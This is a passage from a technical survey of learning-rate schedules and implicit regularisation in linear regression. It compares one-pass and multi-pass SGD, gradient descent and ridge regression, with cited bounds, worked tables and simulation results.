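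The search and the theory use different assumptions, so they cannot confirm each other in detail. The regression task in the search has eigenvalues spread evenly between zero and a maximum, so it has no spectrum exponent a. The search also scores schedules by training loss, in runs of 1,000 to 1,600 steps that end before the loss levels off, whereas the theory minimises the error on new data. On the neural networks, weight decay (an explicit penalty on large weights) strongly changed the best shape.

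Li and colleagues tested the predicted effect of task difficulty on neural networks, using a constant phase followed by linear decay. A small network learning functions on a circle did best with decay from the start when the function was smooth and easy, and with decay over the last half of the run when it was rougher. An image network trained on CIFAR-100 did best with decay right after the warm-up when the task was only to tell animals from other objects, and with decay over the last 40 per cent of the run when the task was to recognise all 100 classes. Both times, a later decay worked better for the harder task, as the theory predicts. But they did not retune the peak step size for each decay length, and the image results are means of only three runs.

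Bordelon and Mori looked instead at how the best starting step size changes with the length of the run. Under a decaying schedule, it should shrink as runs get longer if the target is easy and stay the same if the target is hard. In experiments, it stayed about the same for an image network on CIFAR-5M, a dataset large enough for one-pass training, which suggests a hard target. It shrank for a language model with 125 million parameters, which suggests an easy target, but this is less certain because the model was trained with the Adam optimiser, which the theory doesn't cover.

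The functional scaling law has also predicted loss curves in language-model training. Wang and colleagues fitted its constants to the curves of a model with about 100 million parameters under two schedules. The fitted formula then accurately predicted the curve under a constant-then-decay schedule, for both Adam and SignSGD. A formula with seven fitted constants can match a smooth curve even if the linear model is the wrong explanation, although predicting a schedule outside the fit is a harder test. Li and colleagues also cite Luo and colleagues, who fitted a related formula to language models and solved numerically for the best schedule, which held the step size constant and then decayed it with an exponent of about 1.5. If the exponent is 2a − 1, as in linear regression, then a = 1.25, and the spectrum falls slowly enough for linear or cosine decay to reach the optimal rate.

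## One strong direction and many weak ones: SGD, gradient descent and ridge regression

Instead of relying on a schedule to limit how much noise a linear model fits, a user can add an explicit penalty. Ridge regression chooses the weights w that minimise

(1/N) Σ_i (y_i − ⟨w, x_i⟩)² + τ‖w‖²,

where τ is the strength of the penalty. (Most papers write λ for it, but here λ is an eigenvalue.) Gradient descent has no penalty. It starts at zero and at every step uses the average gradient over all N examples,

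w ← w + (γ/N) Σ_i (y_i − ⟨w, x_i⟩) x_i,

and the user limits the fit by stopping it after t steps. Ridge regression and gradient descent are batch methods: they work with the whole training set at once, unlike one-pass SGD.

### How a penalty corresponds to a total step size

All three methods learn strong directions more fully than weak ones. Along a direction with eigenvalue λ, ridge regression with penalty τ leaves a share τ/(λ + τ) of the signal unlearned. Gradient descent leaves (1 − γλ)^t after t steps of size γ, or about exp(−λT) with T = γt. The mean of the last SGD iterate also leaves about exp(−λT), where T is the sum of the step sizes. The eigenvalue that separates mostly learned from mostly unlearned directions is about τ for ridge regression and 1/T for the other two methods, so a penalty of τ corresponds to a total step size of 1/τ.

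The table gives the unlearned share for τ = 0.01 and for 1,000 steps at step size 0.1, which makes T = 100.

| Eigenvalue | Ridge regression | Gradient descent, or last iterate of SGD | Average of all SGD iterates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 10⁻⁴⁶ | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.00004 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 0.001 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.0001 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.995 |

The methods nearly agree below the threshold but differ greatly above it, where ridge regression behaves much like averaged SGD. If we run gradient descent with very small steps, stop it at a random time drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1/τ, and average the resulting weights, we get exactly the ridge solution. Ridge regression therefore retains some of the early, mostly unlearned weights, just as a full average does.

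Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, describe the same difference in terms of penalties. They prove that stopped gradient descent, in the limit of small steps, minimises the squared error plus a penalty whose strength depends on the direction:

λ/(exp(λT) − 1).

With T = 100, the equivalent ridge penalty is 0.00995 at λ = 0.0001 and 0.0058 at λ = 0.01, but about 10⁻⁴⁴ at λ = 1. Gradient descent penalises weak directions about as much as ridge regression with τ = 1/T, and hardly penalises strong directions at all.

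Ali and colleagues also show that, at τ = 1/T, gradient descent's total error is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression. This holds for any target if we measure error by the distance to the true weights or by predictions at the training points. Gradient descent never leaves a larger share of the signal unlearned than ridge regression does. The share it learns is at most 1.2985 times as large, and noise error depends on the square of that share, so its noise error is at most 1.69 times as large.

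For predictions on new data, Ali and colleagues could prove the bound only on average over random targets with no preferred direction, and they left the general case open. Perfectly tuned ridge regression is optimal on average for such targets. Tuned gradient descent has at most 1.22 times the error of ridge, and in a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features the ratio was 1.0036. A follow-up by Ali, Dobriban and Tibshirani, *The Implicit Regularization of Stochastic Gradient Flow for Least Squares* (2020), models mini-batch SGD on a fixed training set and finds a ratio of 1.0032 in its numerical examples.

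In practice, a user can try only a limited number of settings. Richards, Dobriban and Rebeschini (2022), in *Comparing Classes of Estimators*, compare the first k iterates of gradient descent with k evenly spaced ridge penalties, again for targets with no preferred direction. They measure how far the best candidate in each set falls short of perfectly tuned ridge regression. The shortfall of gradient descent can be arbitrarily many times smaller than that of the ridge penalties if the eigenvalues of the sample covariance fall more slowly than 1/i and there is little noise, or arbitrarily many times larger if the eigenvalues fall faster than 1/i.

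Richards and colleagues also find the best set of k candidates when all the eigenvalues are equal and the noise level is known only to lie in some range. These candidates are the iterates of gradient descent with a polynomially decaying step size. Here the schedule determines which penalties the user can try, rather than how much noise remains in the last iterate.

### When one pass of SGD matches ridge regression

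A single pass of SGD has a limited total step size, so it cannot match the effect of an arbitrarily small ridge penalty. Zou, Wu and colleagues (2021) study how many more examples SGD needs to make up for this in *The Benefits of Implicit Regularization from SGD in Least Squares Problems*. They assume Gaussian features, use a constant step size and average the second half of the iterates.

Let N be the number of examples given to ridge regression, and S the total signal. If ridge regression has an excess risk below σ², SGD with a tuned step size matches it up to a constant factor when its number of examples is at least

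(1 + S/σ²) × F × log(F √(SN/σ²)) × N, where F = tr H/(Nλ_N).

If there are fewer than N directions, the smallest eigenvalue replaces λ_N. F is close to 1 for a flat spectrum and grows as the spectrum gets steeper. With 10,000 examples, 10,000 directions and S = σ², the spectrum λ_i = 1/i has F = 9.8, and the condition requires about 135 times as many examples. For λ_i = 1/i², F is about 16,000 and the condition requires about 470,000 times as many. The theorem is therefore useful only for slowly falling spectra. For eigenvalues i^(−a) with a at most 1, a constant signal-to-noise ratio and no more than about N dimensions, the required increase in examples reduces to a factor of log²N.

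The dependence on F reflects a limitation of SGD, not just of the proof. Zou and colleagues give an example with two directions, whose eigenvalues are 1 and 1/(NF), and a target that lies entirely along the weaker one. Least squares with no penalty solves for two weights and has an excess risk of order σ²/N, but SGD needs at least about NF steps to learn the weak direction. The dependence on S/σ² has a similar cause. When the labels are almost noiseless, the task is mostly optimisation, which a single pass of SGD does poorly.

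SGD needs no extra examples, up to constant factors in the risk, if the features follow the single-eigenvector model. This also holds for Gaussian features if little of the signal lies in the weak directions, and for slowly falling spectra on average over targets with no preferred direction.

Ridge regression can need almost the square of the number of examples that SGD needs. Zou and colleagues prove this with a problem that has one strong direction, which carries the whole signal, and many weak directions with equal eigenvalues. For instance, with 10,000 Gaussian examples and σ² = 1, the strong direction could have eigenvalue 1 and a true weight of 1, and 10,000 weak directions could have eigenvalue 0.01 and no signal. Ridge regression then needs a penalty of about 0.1 to keep noise out of the weak directions, but this leaves 9 per cent of the strong weight unlearned. Its best excess risk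 is about 0.017.

A constant step size of 0.00039 gives SGD a total step size of 3.9, which leaves 2 per cent of the strong weight unlearned and keeps out most of the noise. The last iterate has an excess risk of about 0.0022. Ridge regression would need more than 400,000 examples to reach that level. Gradient descent stopped at a similar total step size does about as well as SGD, so the advantage comes from the exponential shrinkage rather than the single pass.

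On the six 200-feature problems described earlier, Zou and colleagues also measured how many examples SGD and ridge regression, both tuned, needed to reach the same risk. When every target weight was 1, the case least favourable to SGD, SGD needed more examples than ridge regression by a nearly constant factor. When the weights fell as i^(−10), SGD needed far fewer.

### Gradient descent against ridge regression on any problem

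Gradient descent can run for any number of steps, so its total step size has no upper limit. In *Risk Comparisons*, Wu and colleagues use this to settle the question that Ali and colleagues left open. For every ridge penalty, there is a stopping time at which the excess risk of gradient descent is at most a constant times that of ridge regression. The constant may be larger than 1.69, but the result no longer requires the assumption that the target has no preferred direction.

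Their argument starts from a known formula for the excess risk of ridge regression. Up to constant factors, it is

τ̃² Σ_{i ≤ k} (v_i · w*)²/λ_i + Σ_{i > k} λ_i (v_i · w*)² + σ²D/N,

where

τ̃ = τ + (1/N) Σ_{i > k} λ_i and D = k + Σ_{i > k} λ_i²/τ̃².

The cutoff k is roughly the number of eigenvalues above τ̃. The formula has the same form as the one for averaged SGD, but with τ̃ in place of 1/(γN). The effective penalty τ̃ is τ, which the user chooses, plus 1/N times the sum of the eigenvalues in the weak directions.

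Wu and colleagues prove that the same expression, with 1/(γt) in place of τ, is an upper bound on the excess risk of gradient descent. If D is small compared with N, setting t = 1/(γτ) makes the two expressions equal. Otherwise, ridge regression has an excess risk of at least a constant times σ², and gradient descent can match that by stopping at step zero and predicting zero for every example, provided the signal-to-noise ratio is bounded.

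The theorem also assumes features built from independent, light-tailed components, and it averages over the signs of the target's weights for technical reasons. It covers only nonnegative penalties and step sizes up to 1/λ̂, where λ̂ is the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance. Both restrictions matter in the next example.

### A hidden penalty that batch methods keep

Wu and colleagues construct a problem on which gradient descent does not match one-pass SGD, even though it can use every example any number of times. With N examples, the spectrum has one eigenvalue of N^(−0.9) and at least N² − 1 eigenvalues of size 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. The target has weight N^0.45 along the strong direction and zero elsewhere, so the total signal, the eigenvalue times the squared weight, is N^(−0.9) × N^0.9 = 1. With a million examples, the strong eigenvalue is about 0.000004,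 the weight is about 500, and each of the other eigenvalues is at most 10⁻¹².

Together, the weak directions account for nearly all the squared length of an example. We split each x_i into its entry z_i along the strong direction and its tail part u_i, which lies along the weak directions. Each tail part has a squared length of about 1, but two random tail parts are almost perpendicular in so many dimensions, with an inner product of at most about 1/N. If we add a_i u_i to the weights, the prediction for example i changes by about a_i and the other predictions barely change, so each u_i acts as a private feature that the model can use to fit the label of example i.

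Now consider the minimum-norm interpolator. It has some weight w_1 along the strong direction and must make up the rest of each label with the private features, so a_i = y_i − z_i w_1. Its squared length is therefore

w_1² + Σ_i (y_i − z_i w_1)².

Dividing by N gives the ridge objective for the strong feature alone, with a penalty of 1/N. This is exactly what the formula for τ̃ predicts, because the tail eigenvalues sum to about 1. The interpolator has no explicit penalty, yet it leaves a share

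(1/N)/(N^(−0.9) + 1/N) = 1/(1 + N^0.1)

of the strong weight unlearned. With a million examples, this is 20 per cent of the weight, and squaring it gives an excess risk of 0.04.

An explicit penalty only adds to the hidden one. Stopping gradient descent early doesn't help either. In the same approximation, the share of the strong weight learned by total step size T is

N^0.1/(1 + N^0.1) × (1 − exp(−(N^(−0.9) + 1/N)T)),

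which rises steadily towards the interpolator's value and never exceeds it.

One-pass SGD also adds a multiple of each example's tail part to its weights, but it never returns to that example, and the tail part hardly overlaps with those of later examples. The prediction error on the next example therefore still includes all the remaining error along the strong direction. On average, each step multiplies that remaining error by 1 − γN^(−0.9), as it would without the tail. Gradient descent reuses the same examples, whose tail parts already partly fit their labels. The remaining training errors are then too small to move the strong weight all the way to its true value.

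Wu and colleagues prove that gradient descent on this problem has an excess risk of at least order N^(−0.2) for every stopping time, while SGD with a halving schedule has an excess risk of at most order log N/N. The result holds even if the labels contain no noise. With fewer dimensions than examples, by contrast, least squares recovers a noiseless target exactly.

### The example at realistic sample sizes

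The exponents hide how slowly N^0.1 grows. It is only 2 for a thousand examples and 4 for a million. The theorem's schedule starts at 1/(4 tr H), which is about 1/4 here, and halves the step size every N/ln N steps. The proof counts only the steps before the first halving. The later phases roughly double the total step size, to N/(2 ln N), so the share of the squared error left along the strong direction is about

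exp(−N^0.1/ln N).

With a million examples this is 0.75, far worse than gradient descent's 0.04. By this formula, SGD with the theorem's schedule does better than gradient descent only with around 10³⁰ examples or more.

The schedule causes most of this. Noise is negligible in this problem, so small final steps gain almost nothing and use up iterations that could have reduced the error. A constant step size γ leaves exp(−2γN^0.1). The next table compares the two schedules with gradient descent. It omits label noise, which adds at most about 0.002 for σ² = 1.

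| Examples | Gradient descent, run to convergence | SGD, halving from 1/4 | SGD, constant at 1/4 | SGD, constant at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.018 |
| 1 million | 0.040 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.0003 |
| 1 billion | 0.013 | 0.68 | 0.019 | 10⁻⁷ |

With a step size of 1, about half the stability limit for this spectrum, one-pass SGD beats gradient descent at a thousand examples, so the effect does not require very large amounts of data. The advantage of the theorem's schedule, however, is purely asymptotic.

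### Removing the hidden penalty

If weak directions act as a penalty, a user may do better by subtracting some of that penalty. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) reaches this conclusion for models with added pure-noise features. The best explicit penalty is the ideal ridge penalty minus what those features already supply, which can be negative. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) cites experiments by Kobak and colleagues in which a negative penalty was best on real data.

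In the strong-direction example, τ = −0.9/N cancels nine-tenths of the hidden penalty. With a million examples and d = N², the error along the strong direction falls from 0.04 to 0.0006, and the extra error from label noise is only about 0.0001 when σ² = 1. Cancelling the whole penalty would be a mistake, because nothing would limit the noise entering through the private features.

Wu and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent would match ridge regression even with negative penalties if its step size could be as large as 2/λ̂. The weights would overshoot in the strongest directions, but the training error would still fall at every step. The example supports this conjecture. After one step from zero, the strong weight is about γN^(−0.9) times its true value, so one step with γ = N^0.9 gets it almost exactly right. With a million examples, this step size is only 1.25 times the limit in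 the theorem. The tail weights are tiny after this step, and the excess risk is of order 1/N.

The gap between gradient descent and SGD on this problem therefore depends on both the limit on gradient descent's step size and the reuse of examples. The large step works only if the user stops immediately. If gradient descent continues to convergence, the strong weight falls back to the interpolator's value.

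### Spectra without a large hidden penalty

For many spectra, the hidden penalty is too small to matter. Wu and colleagues call a spectrum fast and continuously decaying if there is a constant C such that, for every level μ below λ_1,

(sum of the eigenvalues below μ)/μ ≤ C × (number of eigenvalues above μ).

For λ_i = 1/i² and a level just below 0.01, the left side is about 9.5 and ten eigenvalues lie above the level. The condition holds for exponentially falling eigenvalues and for every power law i^(−a) with a above 1. For the power laws, C can be about 1/(a − 1). The condition fails for the strong-direction example because, if μ is 2/d, the left side is about d/2 but only one eigenvalue lies above the level. It also fails for spectra such as 1/(i log²(i + 1)), which allow benign overfitting.

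To see why this condition is enough, set μ = 1/T, where T is the total step size of gradient descent. If k eigenvalues are above μ, the rest sum to at most Ck/T. The hidden penalty is this sum divided by N, so it is at most Ck/N times the early-stopping penalty, 1/T. It is therefore negligible when gradient descent has learned far fewer directions than there are examples.

Wu and colleagues prove that, under this condition and a bounded signal-to-noise ratio, the excess risk of gradient descent stopped at a suitable time is at most a constant times that of one-pass SGD. The condition restricts only the spectrum, so the target can point in any direction. The guarantee holds with a probability that approaches one only as k grows, so it is weak for problems with just a few strong directions.

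Many papers on SGD assume only that λ_i is at most a constant times i^(−a), which still allows one strong direction followed by a long flat stretch of eigenvalues. Wu and colleagues adapt their example to satisfy this weaker assumption, and SGD still has the faster rate for a between 1 and 1.4.

### Rates for power-law problems

On power-law problems, gradient descent reaches the best possible rate for every target. Ridge regression falls short of it at one end of the range of targets, and SGD at the other. The table gives each method's guaranteed excess risk with the best tuning, in terms of the spectrum exponent a and the source exponent r. It omits the logarithmic factors from the halving schedule.

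| Method | Hard targets, r below (a − 1)/(2a) | r from (a − 1)/(2a) to 1 | r above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | N^(−2ar/(1+2ar)) | N^(−2ar/(1+2ar)) | N^(−2a/(1+2a)) |
| One-pass SGD | N^(−2r) | N^(−2ar/(1+2ar)) | N^(−2ar/(1+2ar)) |
| Gradient descent | N^(−2ar/(1+2ar)) | N^(−2ar/(1+2ar)) | N^(−2ar/(1+2ar)) |

Statisticians use the term saturation for the failure of ridge regression at large r. They had long suspected it, but Wu and colleagues date the first formal proof to 2023. Saturation occurs because the error shrinks slowly in strong directions, where ridge regression leaves about τ/λ_i of the weight unfitted. Its bias error is therefore at least of order τ², even if the whole target lies along v_1. The noise error is of order τ^(−1/a)/N. Balancing the two gives τ = N^(−a/(1+2a)) and a rate that no longer depends on r. For the same reason, a full average of the SGD iterates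 also saturates at r = 1, unlike the last iterate.

Saturation makes little difference when r is only slightly above 1. With a = 2 and r = 2, ridge regression has a rate of N^(−0.80) and the other two methods have N^(−0.89). For a million examples, these rates differ by a factor of about 3.4, ignoring constants. Even for the easiest targets, where the best rate approaches 1/N, the factor is about 16.

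SGD misses the best possible rate only on hard targets, because its total step size is limited, and ridge regression misses it only when r is above 1. The better of the two therefore always achieves the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors.

Gradient descent needs a lot of computation to achieve its rate. For a = 2 and N = 10,000, the easy target with r = 1 needs a total step size of about N^0.4 = 40. At a step size of 0.3, that takes about 130 steps, each using all 10,000 examples, or 1.3 million gradient calculations. One-pass SGD achieves the same rate with 10,000. The hard target with r = 1/8 needs a total step size of about N^(4/3), or 215,000. A single pass at the stability limit reaches only about 6,000, so no schedule can reach the required total without reusing examples.

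## Several passes over the same data

A single pass of SGD cannot fully learn a hard target, because stability limits its total step size T. Making K passes raises this limit K-fold. With a = 2, r = 1/8 and 10,000 examples, the best total step size is about 215,000. Reaching it takes about 35 passes at the largest stable step size, or 215 passes at a step size of 0.1.

From the second pass on, the weights already depend on the example that SGD is about to use, so averaging over a step no longer replaces x xᵀ by H. The run follows the sample covariance instead,

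Ĥ = (1/N) Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ,

which differs from H most in the weak directions. Label noise also behaves differently. In repeated passes, the noise in a label pushes the weights the same way each time, so smaller steps cannot average it out. In a strong direction, the weight settles at the least-squares fit to the sample, whose error adds about σ²/N to the excess risk.

For a power-law spectrum, a run with total step size T learns about T^(1/a) directions. Leaving aside the randomness of the order in which SGD uses the examples, the excess risk is then, up to constants,

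R ≈ T^(−2r) + σ² T^(1/a)/N.

The best one-pass schedule also has to balance these two terms, but with several passes the user can make T as large as they like. Stopping in time therefore matters more, because a run that continues to convergence ends at the minimum-norm interpolator, which fits all the label noise.

### Hard targets and the number of passes

Until 2018, theory recommended a single pass, while practitioners routinely made many. Pillaud-Vivien, Rudi and Bach (2018), in *Statistical Optimality of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Hard Learning Problems*, gave the first proof that several passes can be better. They drew examples at random with replacement, kept the step size constant and averaged all the iterates. For hard targets, the number of passes in their theorem is of order

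N^(a/(1+2ar) − 1),

and the excess risk falls as N^(−2ar/(1+2ar)), compared with N^(−2r) for one pass. For a = 2 and r = 1/8, the number of passes grows as N^(1/3), so a thousand times as much data calls for ten times as many passes. For easy targets the exponent would be negative, and one pass is enough.

The theorem also assumes that no example is unusually large along the weak directions. A parameter μ between 1/a and 1 measures how well this holds, and smaller values are better. At μ = 1/a the result covers every hard target. If μ is at least (1 + 2ar)/a, the guaranteed rate is only N^(−2r/μ), which beats a single pass when μ is below 1.

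Their standard example of a hard target is a function that jumps from −1 to 1, learned from sine and cosine features whose eigenvalues fall as k^(−2) with the frequency k. The signal also falls as k^(−2), so the problem is on the border, where one pass still gives the best rate. With smoother features, whose eigenvalues fall as k^(−4), the same jump has r = 1/8 and a = 4, and the formula gives a number of passes proportional to N. Whether a target is hard therefore depends on the model's features.

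Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues tested the formula on targets whose signal falls as k^(−2), with a between 1.5 and 3 and N between 100 and 1,000 examples. They averaged the number of steps that gave the lowest test error over 100 repetitions. For a = 1.5 and a = 2, this number grew in proportion to N, so the number of passes stayed the same. For a = 2.5 and a = 3, it grew roughly as N^1.25 and N^1.5, as predicted.

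They also fitted a linear model to the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, and the best number of passes again increased with the number of examples. They estimated a = 1.7 and r = 0.18, which makes this a hard target, though r is only just below the border of 0.21. The formula predicts that the number of passes grows as N^0.05, so ten times the data would need about 13 per cent more passes. The MNIST result therefore supports the direction of the effect more than its size.

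### Gradient descent plus a fluctuation error

Zou, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Bounds of Multi-Pass SGD for Least Squares in the Interpolation Regime*, found an exact relation between multi-pass SGD and gradient descent. Suppose there are more weights than examples, so that the minimum-norm interpolator ŵ fits every label exactly. Replacing y_i by ⟨ŵ, x_i⟩ in the SGD update gives

w − ŵ ← (I − γ x_i x_iᵀ)(w − ŵ).

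The label noise no longer appears, because ŵ already contains it. If SGD draws i uniformly from all N examples with replacement, this update on average multiplies w − ŵ by I − γĤ, which is exactly one step of gradient descent. For a given training set, the mean of w_t over all draws is therefore the gradient descent iterate g_t with the same step size and number of steps.

The excess risk is quadratic, so it splits into the risk of the mean and the spread around it:

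E[R(w_t)] = R(g_t) + E‖w_t − g_t‖²_H.

The second term, the fluctuation error, cannot be negative, so SGD with replacement cannot have lower error than gradient descent on average, even when both methods are tuned. A single run of SGD can still do better by chance.

The fluctuation error arises because the gradient on one random example differs from the average gradient. The difference scales with the model's errors on the training examples, so it shrinks as the model fits them. For step sizes below a small multiple of 1/tr H, Zou and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, the fluctuation error after t steps is at most of order

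[(tr H + k/√N)/t + (γ/√N) Σ_{i>k} λ_i] × min(‖ŵ‖², γtY).

Here Y is the mean squared training label, and k can be any index. Early in the run, γtY is smaller than ‖ŵ‖², and the main part of the bound is γY tr H, which is proportional to the step size. Later, ‖ŵ‖² is smaller. In finite dimension d, setting k = d makes the bound fall as 1/t, so a run to convergence has no fluctuation error.

Zou and colleagues drew 128 examples with 256 features, random target weights and noise variance 1. They used the spectra 1/i² and 1/(i log²(i + 10)), ran SGD and gradient descent with step sizes of 0.2 and 0.02, and averaged SGD's results over 100 runs on the same data. Gradient descent had the lower excess risk, as the decomposition implies. One training set is enough because the decomposition holds for each training set separately.

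SGD still needs fewer gradient calculations, since gradient descent computes N of them at every step. Zou and colleagues compare the two methods for eigenvalues i^(−a) and random target weights with the same variance in every direction, which puts the problem on the border between easy and hard. Gradient descent needs about N steps, or N² gradients. SGD needs more steps because its step size must be small to control the fluctuation error, but by their bounds it computes fewer gradients by a factor of about N^(1/2) or N^(1/a), whichever is smaller. With a = 2 and 10,000 examples, SGD would need about a million gradients, compared with 100 million for gradient descent.

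Averaged SGD reaches the same rate on this problem in one pass (10,000 gradients) as the constant-step run does in 100 passes (a million gradients). The extra passes only make up for returning the last iterate of the constant-step run. Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues cite a similar 2017 result by Lin and Rosasco, in which SGD without averaging needed several passes even for easy targets.

### When old examples are as good as new ones

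A decaying step size removes most of the fluctuation error without so many extra steps. Lin, Wu and Bartlett (2025), in *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse*, apply the halving schedule to examples drawn with replacement. Their setting is the scaling-law model described earlier, in which the learner sees only M random combinations of the features. They write b = 1 + 2ar, so the signal in direction i is i^(−b). For hard targets and those on the border (b at most a), the excess risk after K passes is, ignoring logarithms, of order

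M^(−(b−1)) + (KN)^(−(b−1)/a), for K up to N^(a/b − 1).

One pass over KN fresh examples would give the same expression, so up to this number of passes, reusing an example helps as much as drawing a new one, apart from constants. At the maximum number of passes, the second term is of order N^(−(b−1)/b), the best possible rate.

Suppose that a = 4, b = 2.5 and N = 10,000, and that M is large enough not to matter. The limit is then 10,000^0.6, or about 250 passes. The next table ignores constants and logarithms and sets the step size and σ² to 1.

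| Passes | Directions learned | Unlearned signal | Label noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.032 | 0.001 |
| 25 | 22 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| 250 | 40 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 2,500 | 71 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| 25,000 | 126 | 0.001 | 0.013 |

About 250 passes reduce the error from order 0.032 to order 0.004. A single pass would need 2.5 million fresh examples to reach the same error. Running too many passes does little harm at first, because learning more directions takes so many more steps. Ten times too many passes raise the sum of the last two columns by only about a tenth.

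In this range, if the starting step size is at most of order 1/log N, the fluctuation error is at most of the same order as the other terms. SGD then needs about as many steps as gradient descent, but each step uses one gradient instead of N. In the example, SGD computes 2.5 million gradients and gradient descent computes 25 billion. For easy targets with b between a and a + 1, Lin and colleagues find the same rate as for a single pass, so reusing the data can improve only constant and logarithmic factors.

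The simulations used a = 2 and b = 1.5, with the hard target r = 1/8. With 1,000 feature combinations and results averaged over 100 random draws, the fitted exponents were close to the predicted −0.25 for one pass and −0.33 for several. Once there were enough examples that model size limited the error, extra passes no longer changed how the error scaled.

Reusing data also reduces the number of distinct examples needed for a given amount of computation. The best division between model size and number of steps is the same as for one pass, but several steps can use the same example. With a budget C for model size times steps, the number of distinct examples needed falls from order C^(a/(a+1)) to order C^(b/(a+1)). For a = 4, b = 2.5 and C = 10¹⁰, it falls from 100 million to 100,000.

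### The effective reuse rate

These results give rates without constants, so they do not show whether ten passes match one pass over ten times the data or only five times. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025) measure this in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* with the effective reuse rate E(K, N), the factor by which a dataset of N examples would have to grow for one pass to match K passes over the original data. One-pass and K-pass SGD each use their best constant step size and return the last iterate, and the examples are reshuffled before every pass.

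The analysis covers three cases. In the first, the number of dimensions d is fixed, all eigenvalues are positive and the labels are noisy. In the other two, the labels have no noise and each example has only one nonzero coordinate. The eigenvalue for coordinate i is then the frequency of examples along that coordinate times their squared length, and it equals i^(−a).

| Problem | E(K, N) for few passes | E(K, N) for many passes |
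|---|---|---|
| Fixed d, noisy labels | K | (tr H/(4dλ_d)) log N |
| Single coordinates, squared length i^(−c), with a − c > 1 | K | order N^(c/(a−c)) |
| Single coordinates, squared length 1/log^c(i + 1) | K | order log^c N |

"Few" passes means well below a threshold and "many" means well above it, where the threshold is log N in the first case, N^(c/(a−c)) in the second and log^c N in the third. In all three cases, each extra pass at first helps as much as a fresh dataset. The benefit then levels off after a number of passes that grows with N.

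The second case shows most directly why more passes remain useful on larger datasets. SGD can learn a coordinate only if it appears in the data, and N examples contain roughly the first N^(1/(a−c)) coordinates. Over K passes, SGD has enough steps to learn roughly the first (KN)^(1/a) coordinates. While this number is smaller than the number in the data, the number of steps limits learning, so repetition helps. Once the two are equal, at K = N^(c/(a−c)), SGD has learned almost everything the data contain, and only new examples can help. In simulations with a = 4.5 and c = 1, the fitted exponent of N was 0.279, close to the predicted 2/7.

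In the first case, the benefit comes from reducing noise. A constant step size leaves noise of γσ² tr H/2, and γKN must be about log(KN)/(2λ_d) for SGD to learn the weakest direction. More passes allow a smaller step size, so the excess risk is at first

(σ² tr H/(4λ_d)) × log(KN)/(KN).

Label noise in the sample sets a floor of dσ²/N, and further passes don't help once SGD reaches it. If all eigenvalues are equal, E levels off at (log N)/4, which is 2.3 for 10,000 examples and 3.5 for a million. E levels off at a higher value if the spectrum is uneven.

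The growing ceiling in this case depends on the constant step size. Yan and colleagues point out that if the step size falls as 1/t, one pass comes within a constant factor of dσ²/N, so repetition can gain at most a constant factor, of the order of λ_1/λ_d. The theorem also assumes that K is at most of order N^0.1, an exponent they chose for convenience, and N^0.1 exceeds log N only for N above about 10¹⁵. In their simulations with 100 equal eigenvalues and far smaller datasets, E still rose towards K as N grew when K was small, and rose roughly in proportion to log N when K was larger.

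They then trained a language model with 0.3 billion parameters for 100 passes over datasets of between 0.2 and 2 billion tokens, and compared it with one pass over 200 billion fresh tokens. Up to about five passes, repeated data were nearly as good as new data. They defined the saturation point as the number of passes K at which E had fallen to 0.75K. It grew with dataset size, following the line 0.80 log N + 5.21, with N in billions of tokens, so ten times as much data raised it by fewer than two passes. Five datasets over such a narrow range cannot distinguish a logarithm from a small power of N, but they do show that the saturation point depends on N.

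The earlier formula of Muennighoff and colleagues gives the same multipliers for every dataset size. By their fit, four passes are equivalent to one pass over 3.7 times as much data, and no number of passes is equivalent to one pass over more than about 16 times as much. The linear theory suggests that both multipliers should be larger for larger datasets.

### Drawing with replacement and reshuffling

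Sampling with replacement is easier to analyse, but practitioners usually reshuffle the data and use each example once per pass. With two examples and two steps, sampling with replacement uses the same example twice half the time, while reshuffling never does. The draws in a reshuffled pass depend on each other, so the average result of two SGD steps does not equal the result of two gradient descent steps. So the decomposition of Zou and colleagues doesn't apply, and neither does the conclusion that SGD cannot outperform gradient descent.

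SGD with reshuffling can beat gradient descent because its first pass is one-pass SGD. On the problem with one strong direction and very many weak ones, one-pass SGD has a far smaller error than gradient descent has at any stopping time.

With a million examples and a step size of 1, one reshuffled pass gives an excess risk of about 0.0003 on that problem, apart from label noise. A million draws with replacement give at least 0.04 on average, which is the error of gradient descent after the same number of steps. The reshuffled run has to stop early to keep this advantage, because if it continues to convergence, it reaches the same interpolator as any other run started from zero, and its error rises to 0.04.

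In 2022, Zou and colleagues called it an open question whether sampling without replacement can generalise better than sampling with replacement, and the strong-direction problem shows that it can. On ordinary power-law problems, the choice seems to matter much less. Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues repeated their experiments with reshuffling and with a fixed cycle through the data, and the best number of passes scaled the same way. Lin and colleagues proved their rates for sampling with replacement but ran their simulations without it, and the simulated exponents still agreed with the proven ones.

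Wu and colleagues argue that reshuffled SGD, with a suitable step size and stopping time, is at least as good as both one-pass SGD and gradient descent on every problem. Reshuffled SGD is the same as one-pass SGD if it stops after one pass, and it approaches gradient descent if it takes many passes with tiny steps. Since gradient descent is never worse than ridge regression by more than a constant factor, neither is reshuffled SGD. In June 2026 they posed as open questions whether reshuffled SGD can do better than the best of these methods on each problem, and whether there is an even better way to reuse data.

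### Regularisation or better conditioning

If random draws only add error, something else must explain why SGD does well on new data. In *Implicit Regularization or Implicit Conditioning?*, Paquette, Paquette and colleagues (2022) argue that SGD is better at optimising and that its noise doesn't regularise. They study least squares in high dimensions, with examples drawn with replacement, and approximate SGD by a continuous random process with matching noise. They prove that training error and error on new data follow predictable curves in the limit of many dimensions.

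The error on new data has the form

error of SGD = error of gradient flow + ∫ (positive weight) × (training error) ds,

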